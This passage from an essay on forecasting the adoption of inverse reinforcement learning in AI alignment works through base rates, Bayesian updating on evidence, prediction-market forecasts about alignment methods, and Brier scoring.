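- CodeRL, a paper from July 2022, had already trained a code-writing model with rewards from program tests. If the history of verifiable rewards starts there, the wait becomes 30 months, and two of six proposals succeed instead of one of five. The base rate rises to 33 per cent.
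- The table includes only proposals that people still remember. Five forgotten ones that waited at least five years would lower the base rate to one in ten.
- IRL itself dates from around 2000. If its history starts there, the relevant cases are proposals that had already waited more than five years, and none of the four in the table has since reached a major model.

The starting date for IRL depends on whether its early history is relevant. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a strategy discussed before modern language models, which was to apply IRL to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward representing human values, and then train an AI to maximise it. Researchers recognised at the time that this had many problems. Recent experiments are much more modest and often start from a model that already follows instructions.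 We would therefore learn little about the old strategy from their success or failure, which is a reason to start in 2024.

The base rate counts only adoptions that developers disclosed, so it already partly accounts for secrecy. Multiplying it by the chance that a developer would disclose its use of IRL would count secrecy twice. An adjustment makes sense only if developers have become more or less open since the cases in the table.

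### Signs that should move the estimate

The base rate ignores everything specific to IRL. The table lists developments that should change it, with evidence that an outsider could look for.

| Development | Effect on the forecast | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Replication at large scale | Up | Independent gains on a frontier-size model over a full RLHF pipeline at equal cost |
| Shortage of verifiable tasks | Up | Developers reporting that further gains depend on work no program can check |
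| Plentiful expert demonstrations | Up | Large collections of finished human work, with few comparisons |
| Cheaper rivals | Down | Grading against written rules, or distillation, achieving the same results for less |
| Less disclosure | Down | System cards that stop describing the source of the reward |

Replication at large scale should count most, because the largest model trained in the experiments described earlier had 8 billion parameters. Suppose a forecaster gives adoption a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks such a replication is three times as likely in a world where developers go on to adopt IRL as in one where they do not. Seeing the replication would raise the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. A replication by the inventors of the method, on another small model, might be only 1.2 times as likely, which would raise the forecast to 23 per cent.

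A shortage of verifiable tasks would make adoption of IRL's rivals more likely too. A company that wants to train a model to write legal advice cannot rely on a simple test, but it could use expert comparisons, a language model that grades answers against a list of criteria, or debate. The shortage should therefore raise the combined chance that these methods are adopted by more than it raises the chance that IRL is.

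More demonstrations also do little to make adoption of IRL more likely, because supervised fine-tuning can use them with less effort. Stronger evidence would be a developer with abundant demonstrations finding that fine-tuning no longer improves its model but that training on a reward fitted to the same data does. Even then, IRL may not be the better choice if experts can readily compare the model's answers.

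Changes in disclosure, by contrast, can move the forecast in the opposite direction from actual use. In the example above, a successful replication raised the estimate to 43 per cent. If developers then became half as likely to disclose a method as they were in the base-rate cases, the estimate for the public question would fall to about 21 per cent. A forecaster who cares about private use should keep a separate estimate of it at 43 per cent.

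The signs used to forecast adoption can overlap. If a company reports that a cheaper method has solved the problem for which it was testing IRL, the loss of interest in IRL and the success of the other method are largely the same piece of evidence. Counting both in full would make the forecast too low.

### What people expect of future methods

Few public forecasts are directly about IRL, but some researchers have described how they expect developers to align more powerful systems. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who previously worked in computational neuroscience, estimates a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the first transformative AI will be an enhanced language model. He expects developers to align such systems much as they do now, with RLHF, written principles and character training, plus modest additions. He thinks they will probably add a separate model instance that reviews plans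 before the system acts.

If Herd is right, IRL is most likely to be adopted as an extra reward model in an existing pipeline. Assistance games would be less likely to be adopted, because they would need a new kind of training. His essay *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* also distinguishes following instructions from IRL and other attempts to learn human values. A developer that only wants a system to do what its user asks has less need to infer what people value in general.

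In Manifold's market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders gave 17 per cent to the explanation that something like imitation of human data followed by RLHF "just works". This was the highest figure for any explanation shown, and none of the explanations mentions IRL. The percentages are low partly because there are many explanations to choose from. According to the market's description, people assign more probability to an outcome when it is divided into many categories. The same bias could affect a forecast for IRL, because the recommended wording covers training, selecting outputs and checking models. Estimating the probability of each use separately and adding the results can give a higher total than the evidence supports.

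Other forecasts suggest that people do not expect current methods to be enough. In April 2025, traders on Manifold's *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* gave an 11 per cent chance to the scenario in which existing techniques, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, are already largely sufficient. On Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), the median forecast was that 31 per cent of experts would consider the techniques of the time sufficient. This dissatisfaction creates demand for new methods in general, but does not favour IRL over debate, better monitoring or anything else.

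Forecasters are also sceptical of dramatic announcements. *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023), a Metaculus question, concerns the alignment of superintelligence by June 2027. In September 2025, the forecast from 215 people was 1 per cent. Reporting a new training stage that uses IRL would be a far smaller claim, so this forecast puts no useful limit on the chance that IRL will be adopted.

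### Scoring the forecast

After a question resolves, the Brier score measures how far the forecast was from the outcome. It is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. The 33 per cent forecast scores 0.33² = 0.11 if the answer is no and 0.67² = 0.45 if it is yes.

Either score could be misleading for the vaguely worded question. If the judge took the broad reading and answered yes, the forecaster would score 0.45 even if she had been right that no developer would fit a reward to demonstrations. She might have underestimated the chance of the broad reading, or she might have been unlucky.

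Luck still makes a forecast hard to assess, even when the wording is precise. Suppose the true chance of adoption is 20 per cent, and Ana forecasts 20 per cent while Ben forecasts 5 per cent.

| Outcome | Chance | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | 0.040 | 0.0025 |
| Yes | 20% | 0.640 | 0.9025 |
| Average | | 0.160 | 0.1825 |

Ana is the better forecaster and scores better on average, but Ben scores better whenever the answer is no, which happens 80 per cent of the time. The average difference between their scores is 0.0225, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on a single question. They would need about 114 independent questions like this one before the expected difference reached two standard errors. There have been far fewer alignment methods whose adoption anyone could have forecast.

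A single missed forecast is hard to interpret. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI next update its approach to alignment research?* (2022) had a median forecast of 25 June 2023, and the middle 50 per cent of its forecast ran from 20 April to 29 August. The question resolved to 24 February. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters should expect a quarter of outcomes to fall before such a range, so this result alone does not show that the ten participants were poor forecasters.

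Forecasters can learn more from a single question if they write down their reasoning in advance. *AI forecasting two years in* evaluates both the preregistered reasoning and the final numbers for predictions about two AI benchmarks. For IRL, the record should include the probability under each reading of the question, the cases behind the base rate, and the expected effect of each sign on the forecast. If a developer then reports using IRL because fine-tuning on expert work had stopped helping, a forecaster who predicted that reason deserves more credit than one who gave the same probability but expected the judge to count RLHF as IRL.
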